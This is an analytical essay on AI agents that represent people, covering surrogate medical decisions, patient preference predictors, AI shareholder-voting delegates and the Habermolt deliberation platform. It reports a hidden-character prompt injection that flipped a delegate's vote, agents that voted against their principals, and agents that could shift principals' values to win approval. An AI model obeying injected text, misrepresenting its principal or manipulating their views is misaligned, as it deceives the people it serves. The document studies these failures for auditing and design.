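Hens and four-year-olds can't authorise an agent to represent them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Salkin calls someone an informal representative if an audience treats them as speaking for a group that neither elected nor selected them. An AI agent for hens would gain its influence this way, from legislators or farmers who chose to listen to it, but Salkin stresses that this is not a form of authorisation. The hens also couldn't object if the agent got their interests wrong, so people with no stake in the agent's success would have to check its claims about the hens.

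## How has medicine decided for patients who cannot speak for themselves?

When an adult loses the ability to decide, doctors and relatives often have to work out what her earlier views imply about her treatment. Medicine has rules for this, and researchers have tested how well people follow them.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. S, a married woman of 26, has a cardiac arrest at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

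### Directives, substituted judgement and best interests

Medicine usually tries three standards in turn, an order that the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock set out in *Deciding for Others* (1989). Doctors first look for an advance directive, in which the patient recorded, while still competent, what treatment she would want. If there isn't one, or it doesn't cover the situation, a surrogate, usually a relative, uses substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would if she could. If nobody can tell what she would choose, the surrogate goes by her best interests and picks whatever most promotes her well-being.

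An advance directive records an expressed preference, and the best-interests standard requires representing the patient's interests. Substituted judgement means choosing as the patient would. It is harder to place because predicting a patient's behaviour can mean predicting choices that defeat her own aims. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, consider a patient whose morbid fear of needles stopped him from consenting to intravenous drugs. A surrogate who only predicted his choice would refuse the drugs. Earp and colleagues think the surrogate should accept them, because the aim is to follow the patient's deeper values rather than his irrational fears or passing moods.

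On that reading, substituted judgement is dispositional representation with a short list of ideal conditions. But somebody still has to decide which refusals come from irrational fear, and a surrogate who disagrees with a refusal may too readily call it a phobia.

Substituted judgement also requires us to imagine S making a decision, which is odd because she would not be in a vegetative state if she could make one. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court had this problem with Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman on a ventilator. It asked what she would decide if she were miraculously lucid for a while and understood the condition to which she would soon return. This resembles Smith's advice to the angry squash player, since Quinlan, while lucid, would be choosing for herself as an unconscious patient.

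An advance directive makes this unnecessary, but most people never write one, and even when they do, others may not follow it. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues, in which 5,965 people read descriptions of seriously ill older adults and said what a surrogate should choose. The table shows how often respondents recommended life-sustaining treatment.

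| The patient's directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
| Requests comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

A request for treatment made a large difference, but most recommendations for patients with dementia still went against that request. The patients were imaginary, and real surrogates might be more likely to follow a patient's request. The respondents may also have doubted that a directive written in good health still reflected what the patient wanted. That doubt is sometimes justified. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed theirs unpredictably.

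### How well relatives predict

Incapacitated patients cannot say what they want, so researchers put hypothetical cases to people who are well. They ask a person whether she would want, say, a ventilator after a major stroke, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer.

David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed this research in 2006. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, their review covered 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and more than 90% of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates correctly predicted what the patient wanted 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* adds that accuracy was 79% for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% for dementia. The claim by some writers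 that surrogates do no better than chance is too harsh as a summary of the review, but it is nearly true of dementia, where families often have to decide.

Relatives can be highly accurate and still know very little. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a later study of 200 pairs, asked about treatment for a hypothetical stroke. In one scenario the patient could have tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment.

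| | Patient wants tPA | Patient refuses tPA |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts "yes" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts "no" | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right about 192 of the 200 patients (96%). But if they had all said "yes" without thinking about the patient, they would have been right about 195. Of the five patients who would have refused the drug, only one had a surrogate who predicted the refusal.

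The study therefore also used a statistic called kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed agreement, and e is the agreement expected if patients and surrogates answered "yes" and "no" at these rates but independently of each other. In this scenario p is 0.96 and e is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, so κ is only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the study's other three scenarios κ was lower, and in one it was slightly below zero.

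The 2006 review found that earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve surrogates' accuracy, and that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, includes some more hopeful results. In a 1997 study, surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. A guided conversation about values may help more than one about specific treatments such as ventilators, because values also apply to situations that nobody thought to mention.

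Part of surrogates' error probably comes from relatives answering what would be best for the patient when the researcher asked what she would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences, and a review in which family members predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgement.

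### Predicting from similar people, or from the patient's own words

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler published a detailed proposal for a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the population about hypothetical treatments and record characteristics such as each person's age, sex, education and religion. An algorithm would then find people similar to an incapacitated patient and estimate the probability that she would want a given treatment. If 80% of women similar to her said they would refuse long-term tube feeding, the predictor would estimate a probability of about 80% that she would refuse it too. Rid and Wendler intended the predictor mainly as extra evidence for surrogates and doctors.

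To build the personalised version, which Earp and colleagues call the P4, developers would fine-tune a language model by training it further on text by or about the patient. This could include medical records, questionnaires, emails and social media posts. Developers could train the model more times on a medical questionnaire than on a shopping history, to give the questionnaire more influence. The P4 might then predict that S would want the feeding to continue, even if most women like her would refuse it. It would also predict how strongly she held this preference and how much she would want her family to be involved.

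A P4 could also give reasons that the family can check. In one example, it points to a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the condition of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The family could find the email and consider whether he meant it or was only upset that day. However, a model can give a good reason for a prediction it reached in some other way.

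Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that the model might fall back on the majority view in its original training data in the very cases where a patient disagreed with it. The trustee models in the last section drifted in a similar way. Earp and colleagues replied that this risk depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and that only testing will show how serious it is.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

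Starke and Jox have since helped build a predictor. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about individual preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%. All three models, including the one that used only demographic facts, predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did.

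Language models have reached similar accuracy on an easier test. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between treatments that differed in features such as expected survival and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. After seeing only five, it was 53% accurate, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

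A second experiment in Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* used 605 synthetic patients deciding whether to accept a donated kidney. GPT-4's accuracy in predicting their decisions rose from 75.5% when given one earlier choice to 80.0% when given five. But a statistical model had generated these choices from fixed preferences. Real patients can panic or change their minds, so this result doesn't show how well GPT-4 would predict their choices.

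The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The figure is the developers' own, and as the stroke study shows, a high agreement rate means little unless we know how often a simple guess would be right.

Like a comparison with investors' real votes, these tests measure only how accurately a model predicts behaviour, whereas Earp and colleagues want the P4 to identify a patient's considered values. If a patient's values favoured the intravenous drugs but he refused them out of fear, the test would count a prediction that correctly reflected his values as a mistake.

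### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) argued that it might be wrong to use a predictor even if it were more accurate than a husband or wife, because of a problem that legal scholars call naked statistical evidence. Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian at night, nobody sees which company's bus it was, and one company runs 80% of the buses on that road. Many people think a court should not hold that company liable on the 80% figure alone, although they might accept an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time. Sharadin concluded that if this is a serious problem in court, it is also a serious problem for using a predictor to tell S's family what 80% of similar women would want.

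One explanation of the difference is that an eyewitness would probably have said something else if a different company's bus had been there, whereas each company's share of the traffic would have been the same. Likewise, if S had wanted the feeding, 80% of those surveyed would still have been against it, but her husband would presumably have given a different answer.

The stroke study casts doubt on that presumption. In another scenario, which offered a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates predicted "yes" for 2 of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure and for 9 of the 181 who did not. Their answers hardly depended on what the patient wanted. A P4 might do better by this measure, because its prediction could change if the patient's emails had been different. So the objection is strongest against predictors that use only demographic facts, but it may also apply to many relatives.

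Stephen John has defended a stricter view. In its strongest form, as Earp and colleagues present it, a surrogate should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient considered or would have considered. S might have thought about her faith and her parents, but she would hardly have asked what other women of 26 tend to choose.

E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler replied in 2022 that such objections give no good reason to reject the predictor. One argument for their view is that evidence about what someone wants is different from her reasons for wanting it. If S's sister shares most of her opinions, the family can learn about S's wishes by asking what her sister would choose, even though S would have decided for her own reasons and not by copying her sister.

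Marco Annoni raises a more basic objection in *It is not about autonomy* (2024). He argues that autonomy consists in making one's own choices, so delivering the right treatment isn't enough to respect it. If a doctor operated on a competent woman without asking, because he had correctly predicted that she would agree, she could still complain that the choice was hers to make. This seems right, but S can't make the choice, so her family isn't taking it away from her. Annoni suggests other justifications for using predictors, such as honouring a patient's identity or easing the burden of the decision on her relatives.

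Patients can also care about who decides. If S had said, "Let my husband choose, even if he gets it wrong," a perfect prediction of her treatment preferences would not entitle the hospital to overrule him. Surrogates tend to want this authority too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests.

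John Phillips and David Wendler (2015) avoid some of these difficulties by reinterpreting substituted judgement. On their "endorsed life" approach, the surrogate asks what kind of life the patient valued for herself while competent and chooses the treatment that fits it best, rather than trying to reconstruct a decision the patient never made. If S had organised her life around physical independence, that would count against years of tube feeding, and her family wouldn't have to imagine what she would say if she woke up for an hour.

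This is close to dispositional representation, but it relies on an endorsement that the patient actually gave. The surrogate must apply that endorsement to a question the patient never considered, and it may be too general to settle the question. For example, S might have valued both independence and a faith that forbids withdrawing food, and her husband and parents could still disagree about which mattered more to her.

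### Two legal answers

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, anyone who decides for an adult who lacks capacity must act in her best interests. The Act treats the patient's views as part of her best interests and has no separate standard of substituted judgement. The decision-maker must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she could decide. They must also consult people such as her carers where practicable, and help her take part as far as she can. A valid advance refusal of treatment is binding if it applies to the situation.

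The patient's wishes can carry great weight under this test. In a 2015 case, a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused to let surgeons amputate his severely infected foot, although he would probably die without the operation. The judge visited him in hospital and decided that forcing the operation on him was not in his best interests. But the patient's wishes need not prevail. The UK Supreme Court said so in 2013, while also saying that applying the Act's test means considering matters from the patient's point of view.

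In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects best interests as a standard for adults. The comment interprets a treaty that the United Kingdom has ratified, but it does not bind British courts. The committee wants states to end systems in which others decide for disabled people, and to help them decide for themselves instead. If nobody can determine what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee says the decision must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

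These answers lead to different decisions if the widower from the last section develops dementia and can no longer decide where to live. Suppose everything he has said and done suggests that he would want to stay in his flat, whatever the danger. Under the English Act, the decision-maker must take this seriously but could still move him if another fall was likely to kill him. Under the General Comment, the decision-maker should let him stay, because that is the best interpretation of what he wants.

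The committee's standard better protects the widower from officials who confuse their own values with his welfare, but it gives less help when a person's wishes conflict or there is no evidence of them. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, meaning her deeply held values and commitments, from her preferences, which may be only her present inclinations. If the widower now packs a suitcase every evening and asks to leave, the decision-maker has to choose between his will and his preferences. And if S never said or did anything that bears on tube feeding, doctors may have nothing to interpret under the committee's standard, whereas the English Act still requires them to consider her welfare.

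### Patients who cannot answer, and voters who can

Earp and colleagues defend the P4 by comparing it with current practice, in which an anxious relative has to guess or the patient has no relatives at all. S's doctors can't ask her what she wants, so 70% accuracy might be a real gain for her family. But the investor's agent can message the investor, so the same accuracy is a poor reason to cast her vote without contacting her.

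The closer medical comparison is with people who can still decide for themselves. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she is competent. Her approval would then provide much of the justification that has to come from accuracy in S's case. Asking her would also give her a chance to reconsider.

A few voters are in S's position, such as a shareholder in a coma whose fund must vote before she can recover. But most voters can answer a question, and doctors use none of the three standards for patients who can do that. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that an adult who still has capacity decides for herself.

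## Who can check that an agent represents its principal faithfully?

Most voters can answer a question themselves, so they can say when an agent has misrepresented them. But people want an agent partly for ballots they haven't studied, where a voter's own answer may be no better informed than the agent's guess. Whether the voter or anyone else could catch a mistake depends on what the agent is meant to represent: her reflective judgement, her behaviour or her interests.

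This matters for the argument that only dispositional representation can be legitimate, because part of that argument is that nobody can verify the alternatives.

### What would show that the agent was wrong

| Target | Evidence of a mistake | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The investor votes without seeing the agent's prediction, and votes the other way | Anyone with access to both votes |
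| Interests | The widower is worse off after the move than he would have been in his flat | Nobody for him alone; an auditor for groups of similar people |
| Reflective endorsement | The investor goes through R, the chosen process of reflection, and rejects the vote cast in her name | The investor, if she goes through R; otherwise nobody |

Behaviour is the easiest to check. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes building an AI to vote like ISS, a firm that advises fund managers on shareholder ballots. He gave it 35 real proposals and compared its recommendations with ISS's votes. With the right prompt, the AI agreed with ISS more than 90% of the time, though small changes to its wording noticeably changed this figure. Anyone with the same proposals and votes could repeat the comparison without knowing why ISS votes as it does.

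But ISS keeps voting, whereas an investor who hands her ballots to an agent no longer casts votes that can be compared with the agent's. The agent could return a random one in twenty ballots to her, keep its own vote on each sealed until she had voted, and then show her both. In an election with a secret ballot, she would have to compare the votes privately or let her device report only how often they agreed.

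Interests are harder to check, because the widower can't live in both buildings at once. If the new building had too few places and the cooperative assigned them by lottery, an auditor could compare the falls, friendships and moods of residents who moved with those of residents who stayed. This would test the agent's estimate for people like him in general, though not for him in particular. Some interests, such as the investor's savings, are easier to measure. An auditor can also catch some bad estimates without knowing anyone's interests, because the agent contradicts itself, as one of the trustee models in Fulay and colleagues' experiment did when it voted for both high and low tariffs. But if the agent uses an objective list, no observation could show that it gave friendship too much weight compared with safety.

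The investor can check an agent's claim about her reflective judgement only by reflecting on the question herself. Once she has, she no longer needs the agent for that ballot, and she can't unread the papers to find out whether reading them in a different order would have changed her mind. A deliberative poll of a random sample of investors would show an auditor how accurate the agents are on average, but it couldn't establish whether an agent was right about any particular investor outside the sample.

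Reflective endorsement is therefore much harder to verify than behaviour, and at least as hard to verify as interests. Someone who favours dispositional representation could reply that the principal's own objection counts for more against a dispositional agent. If the widower says that moving would be bad for him, an interest agent might still be right to disagree. If the investor says she would never vote a certain way, a behavioural agent might still be right that she would, because people can mispredict their own behaviour. But if she goes through R and then rejects the vote, the dispositional agent was wrong, even if its records supported that vote. The principal does have this special authority, but nobody can use it to check the agent until she has gone through R.

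A forum post called *AI that represents you can’t be neutral* also claims that only the person represented can verify a model of how she interprets the world. Yet its test doesn't involve that person. A model reads the first half of an autobiography and answers questions about the second. One question was how the Japanese reformer Yukichi Fukuzawa would characterise a man who had studied naval arts under the Dutch and later helped to prevent a military conflict. Models given only text or facts from the first half took the man to be the captain Fukuzawa had served under. A model that also had a summary of Fukuzawa's patterns of reasoning correctly identified him as the second-in-command.

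Anyone can check that answer in the book, but identifying the right man is mostly a matter of fact, so it is weak evidence that the model understood Fukuzawa's outlook. A commenter objected that people write autobiographies late in life, so the first half will contain hints about the second. A diary would be better, since its author doesn't know what the next entry will contain, but then the test would cover only people who keep diaries.

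### Thirty students and ten proposals

A class at Stanford's business school built personal agents and then tested them. *Training AI to Govern for Us*, which the instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, reports that thirty undergraduates first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals in a survey, without knowing that their votes would later be used to test their agents. In class, each student talked to an agent about how they wanted to vote. The software added their answers to the agent's instructions, without further training the underlying model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents then voted on the same proposals. On average they matched their students' earlier votes 62% of the time, and two agents matched all ten.

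The agents did better than random guessing, which would match about 50%. The post doesn't compare them with a rule that always picks the more popular answer in the class, which might have done just as well.

The post puts the odds of two perfect scores, if the agents were tossing coins, at something like 1 in 4,600. This seems too long. A single agent would match ten votes by luck with probability p = (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The probability that at least two of 30 agents would do so is

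1 − (1 − p)³⁰ − 30p(1 − p)²⁹

or about 1 in 2,500. The published figure would be right for 22 agents.

The agents averaged 62%, so coin tossing is also the wrong comparison. If every agent had a 62% chance of matching each vote, the chance of at least two perfect scores would be about 1 in 38. It would be higher still if some students were easier to predict than others, perhaps because they supported nearly everything. One of the two successful students had asked her agent for ten questions she would find really hard, and the other had told his to push back on his answers. Both methods are sensible, but two perfect scores are weak evidence that they work better than the others, and the post itself says they need repeated tests.

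A more serious problem is that the class wanted agents that would vote as the students would if they had carefully read each proposal, but the answer key consisted of yes-or-no survey answers from before the interviews. Matching those answers shows that an agent is consistent with what its student said earlier, but not what the student would think after reflection. Suppose a student realises while defending her views in the interview that she was wrong about three of the ten proposals. An agent that follows her new views exactly will score 70%, while one that misses her change of mind could score 100%.

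The class could fix this by having students vote again after the interview, and once more after an hour with the companies' documents. A dispositional agent should match the last set of votes best. But ten votes are still too few to judge one person's agent, because an agent that matches 70% of votes in the long run will match at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time.

Votes become even harder to interpret when agents can trade them. In the next experiment, the students' agents bargained over three contested proposals, and each agent had a hundred tokens to spend on deals. The students could read their agents' reasoning but couldn't intervene. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most.

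A third agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. The student thought this trade reflected his preferences better than anything else the agent did, though according to the post it may have been a fluke. An auditor who only compared votes with preferences would have counted the trade as a mistake. To check an agent that bargains, an auditor must also know how much the principal cares about each question and what she would refuse to trade. Almost none of the class's agents had that information about their own students.

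### What Habermolt's users corrected

The same problem has arisen on Habermolt, a deliberation platform in public use. Each user's agent interviews them and records what it learns in a text document, called its memory. In every deliberation it joins, the agent uses this memory to write a short opinion in the user's name. It can join deliberations autonomously, on a schedule the user sets, if it judges that it knows enough about their views. A user can also send it to a specific deliberation, in which case it first interviews them on the topic. The agents propose and rank statements that the group might agree on, and the platform works out a winner. Users can edit the memory, the opinion and the ranking at any time, and the platform then recalculates the result.

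*HABERMOLT* describes a platform that had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Its builders had no independent record of what users thought, so they looked for a sign of misrepresentation. Agents that represent different people should give different opinions, so the builders scored each pair of opinions in the same deliberation by how close they were in meaning, with higher scores for closer pairs. Opinions that agents wrote autonomously averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories of their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike.

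This suggests that the agents filled gaps in their knowledge with the underlying model's default views. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Similarity also can't show which users the agents got wrong, and an agent that invented an eccentric opinion for every user would score very well on this measure.

Users therefore have to find individual errors themselves. Every week, another model scores each agent's recent actions for the risk that they misrepresent the user, and the platform emails the user about the riskiest one. But this model checks the actions against the agent's memory, so if the agent misunderstood the user in the interview, its opinion will match the mistaken memory and the email may never mention the error.

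Of the 91 Habermolt users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have checked what their agents submitted. If every revision corrects a misrepresentation, the revision rate of about 9% equals the share of users who were misrepresented multiplied by the share of those users who noticed and corrected it. The rate would be the same if agents misrepresented 9% of users and all of them corrected it, or if agents misrepresented 90% and one in ten did.

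Some users may also have revised an opinion because they changed their minds. The platform can't distinguish this from a correction of the agent's error, though the paper suggests it could ask users why they made the change. Their answers would help an auditor, because only a correction is evidence against the agent.

The paper's appendix describes 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong. Some users softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. The exaggeration may be partly due to the agents' instructions, which require them to open with a clear claim and forbid hedges such as "however". The instructions are meant to prevent bland opinions, and they let an agent say it has no clear position if the memory doesn't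 show one. But they make it hard for an agent to represent a user who leans one way with reservations.

Three of the 12 exchanges ended without a saved correction. In one, a user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent's new draft conceded this but kept its original conclusion about world government, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction changes only the memory and the opinion in question. The agent may have made the same mistake in several other deliberations, and the user has to find and fix each one, so an agent that takes part in more deliberations leaves its user with more to correct.

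### Is a principal's approval a good test?

Ratification is the principal's actual approval of what an agent has done or proposes to do, so no one has to interpret her silence. It is a useful test of whether the agent represents her faithfully only if she would have rejected something that misrepresented her.

One way to test whether people can check that an agent represents them faithfully is to mix its work with decoys. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat with an AI companion for about a month. An AI then gave four answers to questions on each person's behalf, based on the chats, a survey of the person's values, random values, and what it took to be the opposite of the person's views. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing how the AI had produced it.

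On a question about what the wealthy owe to society, the answers based on chats averaged 4.80 and those based on surveys averaged 4.85. The opposite answers averaged 2.85, so participants could tell the difference. But the answers based on random values averaged 3.55, slightly above the middle of the scale, and some participants said they gave these scores because the answers were pleasant or general. An agent that knew nothing about its principal could therefore get a fair amount of approval by being agreeable. Evaluators need decoy answers like these to know how much of a good agent's score to discount.

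Yun and colleagues also had a model use each person's chats to fill in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. On a six-point scale, the model's answer was within one point of the person's 64% of the time. Two random picks from the scale would be that close 44% of the time. When participants compared a chart of their own answers with a chart of the model's, without knowing which was which, 15 thought their own represented them better and 5 preferred the model's. One of the five then realised she had misread some of the questions.

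After the comparison, participants could read the model's reasons. One man had given the security of his country 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. He said that this was "really true" and that he just didn't think about it. His first answer may have been the better one, since a month of casual chat can easily leave out something a person cares about. A woman had rated caring for nature at 5, and the model gave that 2 as well. She agreed that she cared about nature but did little for it. Both participants accepted the model's reasons, but their agreement alone can't show whether they had learned something or been talked out of a real belief.

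One of the Stanford students asked his agent how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered, and it replied with a principle about transparency that he had never stated but thought was exactly right. At other times the class felt they were letting the AI do their thinking for them.

Ratification works better if the principal answers before seeing the agent's view. Yun and colleagues recommend that an AI first ask users what they think, give reasons for and against its inferences, and link each inference to the messages behind it. The man who doubted his own concern for national security might have held on to that concern if the model had shown him that it had no messages to support its inference.

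A person who approves one of an agent's votes also learns little about how it will vote next time. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes another personal agent, which a political scientist built for himself. He asked it about a proposal to have Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems, and it recommended voting against the proposal for reasons he recognised as his own. He then hid a message in the proposal, using characters that the model could read but people can't see, claiming that large investors supported it. The agent now recommended voting for it.

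Such attacks work only some of the time, and newer models may resist them better. But an auditor can adapt them to test an agent without knowing anything about its principal. The auditor changes details of a proposal that shouldn't matter, such as claims about who supports it, and sees whether the agent's vote changes. If it does, the agent is unreliable whether it is meant to represent the principal's reflective judgement, behaviour or interests.

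### Arguing with an agent that remembers everything

Yun's participants argued with a model that had a month of their messages. An agent with years of records would be harder to contradict. Matthieu Queloz raises this problem in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), his commentary on Lang's proposal for a personalised adviser. If a user denies holding a value, the adviser can tell her that she felt differently "on these 132 prior occasions" and that her denial is an outlier. Queloz thinks the user may find the adviser's superhuman memory and analysis hard to resist, even though he doesn't think this proves the adviser right.

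In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) agrees that she would, but replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she found the pattern in her own journals, she ought to take it seriously.

The journals are a good comparison if the user can read the adviser's records herself. The friends are a weaker comparison because thirty friends each formed their own impression of her, whereas a single model selected and interpreted all 132 occasions. If it mistook the investor's first vote with management for trust in the board, it probably made the same mistake about the next hundred.

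A real change of mind also looks like an outlier when it first happens. If an investor has voted with management 132 times and now disagrees with it, her record makes the change more surprising, even if she has an excellent new reason. But the record can't show whether her new view is a considered judgement or a lapse, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal which of a person's acts are mistakes. The surprise is a good reason for the agent to ask her what has changed. Her answer should then settle how the agent votes, unless she arranged beforehand for it to hold her to her earlier view.

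Queloz also worries that powerful people could use personalised advisers to manipulate users. Lang replies that the adviser he describes would take in information only from its user, so other people could influence it only through the basic assumptions its designers gave it about such things as logic, evidence and how values change. He suggests that designers may need to disclose some of these assumptions. But he admits that it is hard to verify that a supposedly personalised adviser isn't a "Trojan horse" for somebody else's values.

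A user is badly placed to detect an agent that leans slightly towards its maker's politics, because she sees only her own agent and may take the lean for an ordinary misunderstanding. An auditor who ran the same software for thousands of invented users could see whether its errors all leaned the same way. Queloz proposes that the public should be able to contest the norms such systems follow, and Lang agrees, with reservations about how far democratic control should extend. Developers would have to publish those norms for the public to contest them, which would also help an auditor.

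### Agents that change their principals' views

An agent can also appear faithful by changing the principal's views to match its own, even if nobody intends it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's account of Habermolt gives the example of a parent whose agent asks her about banning social media for children under 15. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent would record her answer accurately in either case.

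*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models the problem mathematically. The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a person with values θ assigns to the agent taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The agent's actions can change θ, so the same action can score differently after the agent has influenced the person.

Suppose the investor's present values are θ₁. Her agent could vote for the emissions report, which she would rate 6 out of 10, and leave her values unchanged. Or it could vote against the report and send her a week of articles about the cost of paperwork. She would rate this 2 today, but the articles would change her values to θ₂, and she would then rate it 9. An agent that maximises her later approval will send the articles. An agent that always goes by θ₁ won't, but it will also ignore anything she learns from a fair discussion.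 An agent that acts only when θ₁ and θ₂ agree may hardly ever act. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for cases like this and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

Behavioural and interest agents could exploit the same weakness. An agent that predicts the investor will oppose the report can make its prediction come true by persuading her to oppose it. An agent that judges the widower's welfare by how satisfied he says he is could raise his score by lowering his expectations.

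The influence could be large. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policies in text conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. The AIs shifted opinion 4.6 percentage points further than debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In a separate study, an AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did, so it influenced people's behaviour as well as their stated opinions.

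The AI's advantage over people was greater among participants who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4). An AI representative's principals will often know little about the issue too, because people are most likely to delegate votes on issues they haven't studied.

These systems were told to persuade, but an AI representative need not be. They also persuaded people mainly by giving them information, which is part of almost every version of reflective judgement, so someone who changes her mind after learning relevant facts may have moved closer to her own reflective judgement. But each AI argued for only one side, so we can't tell from the experiment what participants would have concluded after hearing both.

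Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a possible safeguard by limiting an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AIs normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the AI's advantage disappeared, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. Short, slow messages would therefore reduce an agent's influence over a principal deciding whether to ratify its vote, but the agent would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

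An auditor could measure how far agents create the approval they receive. The auditor would take a random sample of investors and a proposal on which their agents have not yet voted. Half the investors would get a draft vote for the proposal with the agent's reasons, and the other half would get a draft vote against it. If 90% of each half approve their draft, at most 10% of investors would have rejected each draft, so at least 80% would have approved whichever one they received. Their approval is almost no evidence of their own views. If 70% approve the draft in favour and 30% approve the draft against, the results are consistent with every investor having a settled view, and approval is much stronger evidence of what investors think.

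The auditor would have to explain the experiment afterwards and let everyone vote again. The results would also describe the group as a whole, but wouldn't identify the investors who would have approved anything. An investor can test whether she is one of them by asking her agent for its best case for the opposite vote and seeing whether she would have approved that too.

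## Does only reflective endorsement make an agent's acts democratically legitimate?

When the investor approves a draft vote, she has agreed to it, even if her agent persuaded her easily. But she hired the agent so that she wouldn't have to approve every vote, and it will cast most of them based on a prediction. On one view, such a vote is legitimate only if the agent has predicted what she would endorse on reflection. No published work seems to argue for this in full, so the argument below is a reconstruction.

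1. A decision made in a person's name binds her only if it expresses her judgement.
2. What she would endorse on reflection expresses her judgement.
3. Her past behaviour may express habit or constraint instead, and nobody can check claims about her judgement that an agent draws from it.
4. An agent that serves her interests puts someone else's judgement in place of hers.
5. Therefore, only an agent that represents her reflective judgement can act legitimately in her name.

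### What the premises leave out

Premise 1 is false if "decision" means the result of a vote, because a legitimate law also binds the people who voted against it. The premise must therefore be about the vote cast in a person's name. Even then, it is too strong for votes people cast themselves. If the investor ticks management's box without reading anything, the fund still counts her vote, and nobody asks whether it expressed a judgement.

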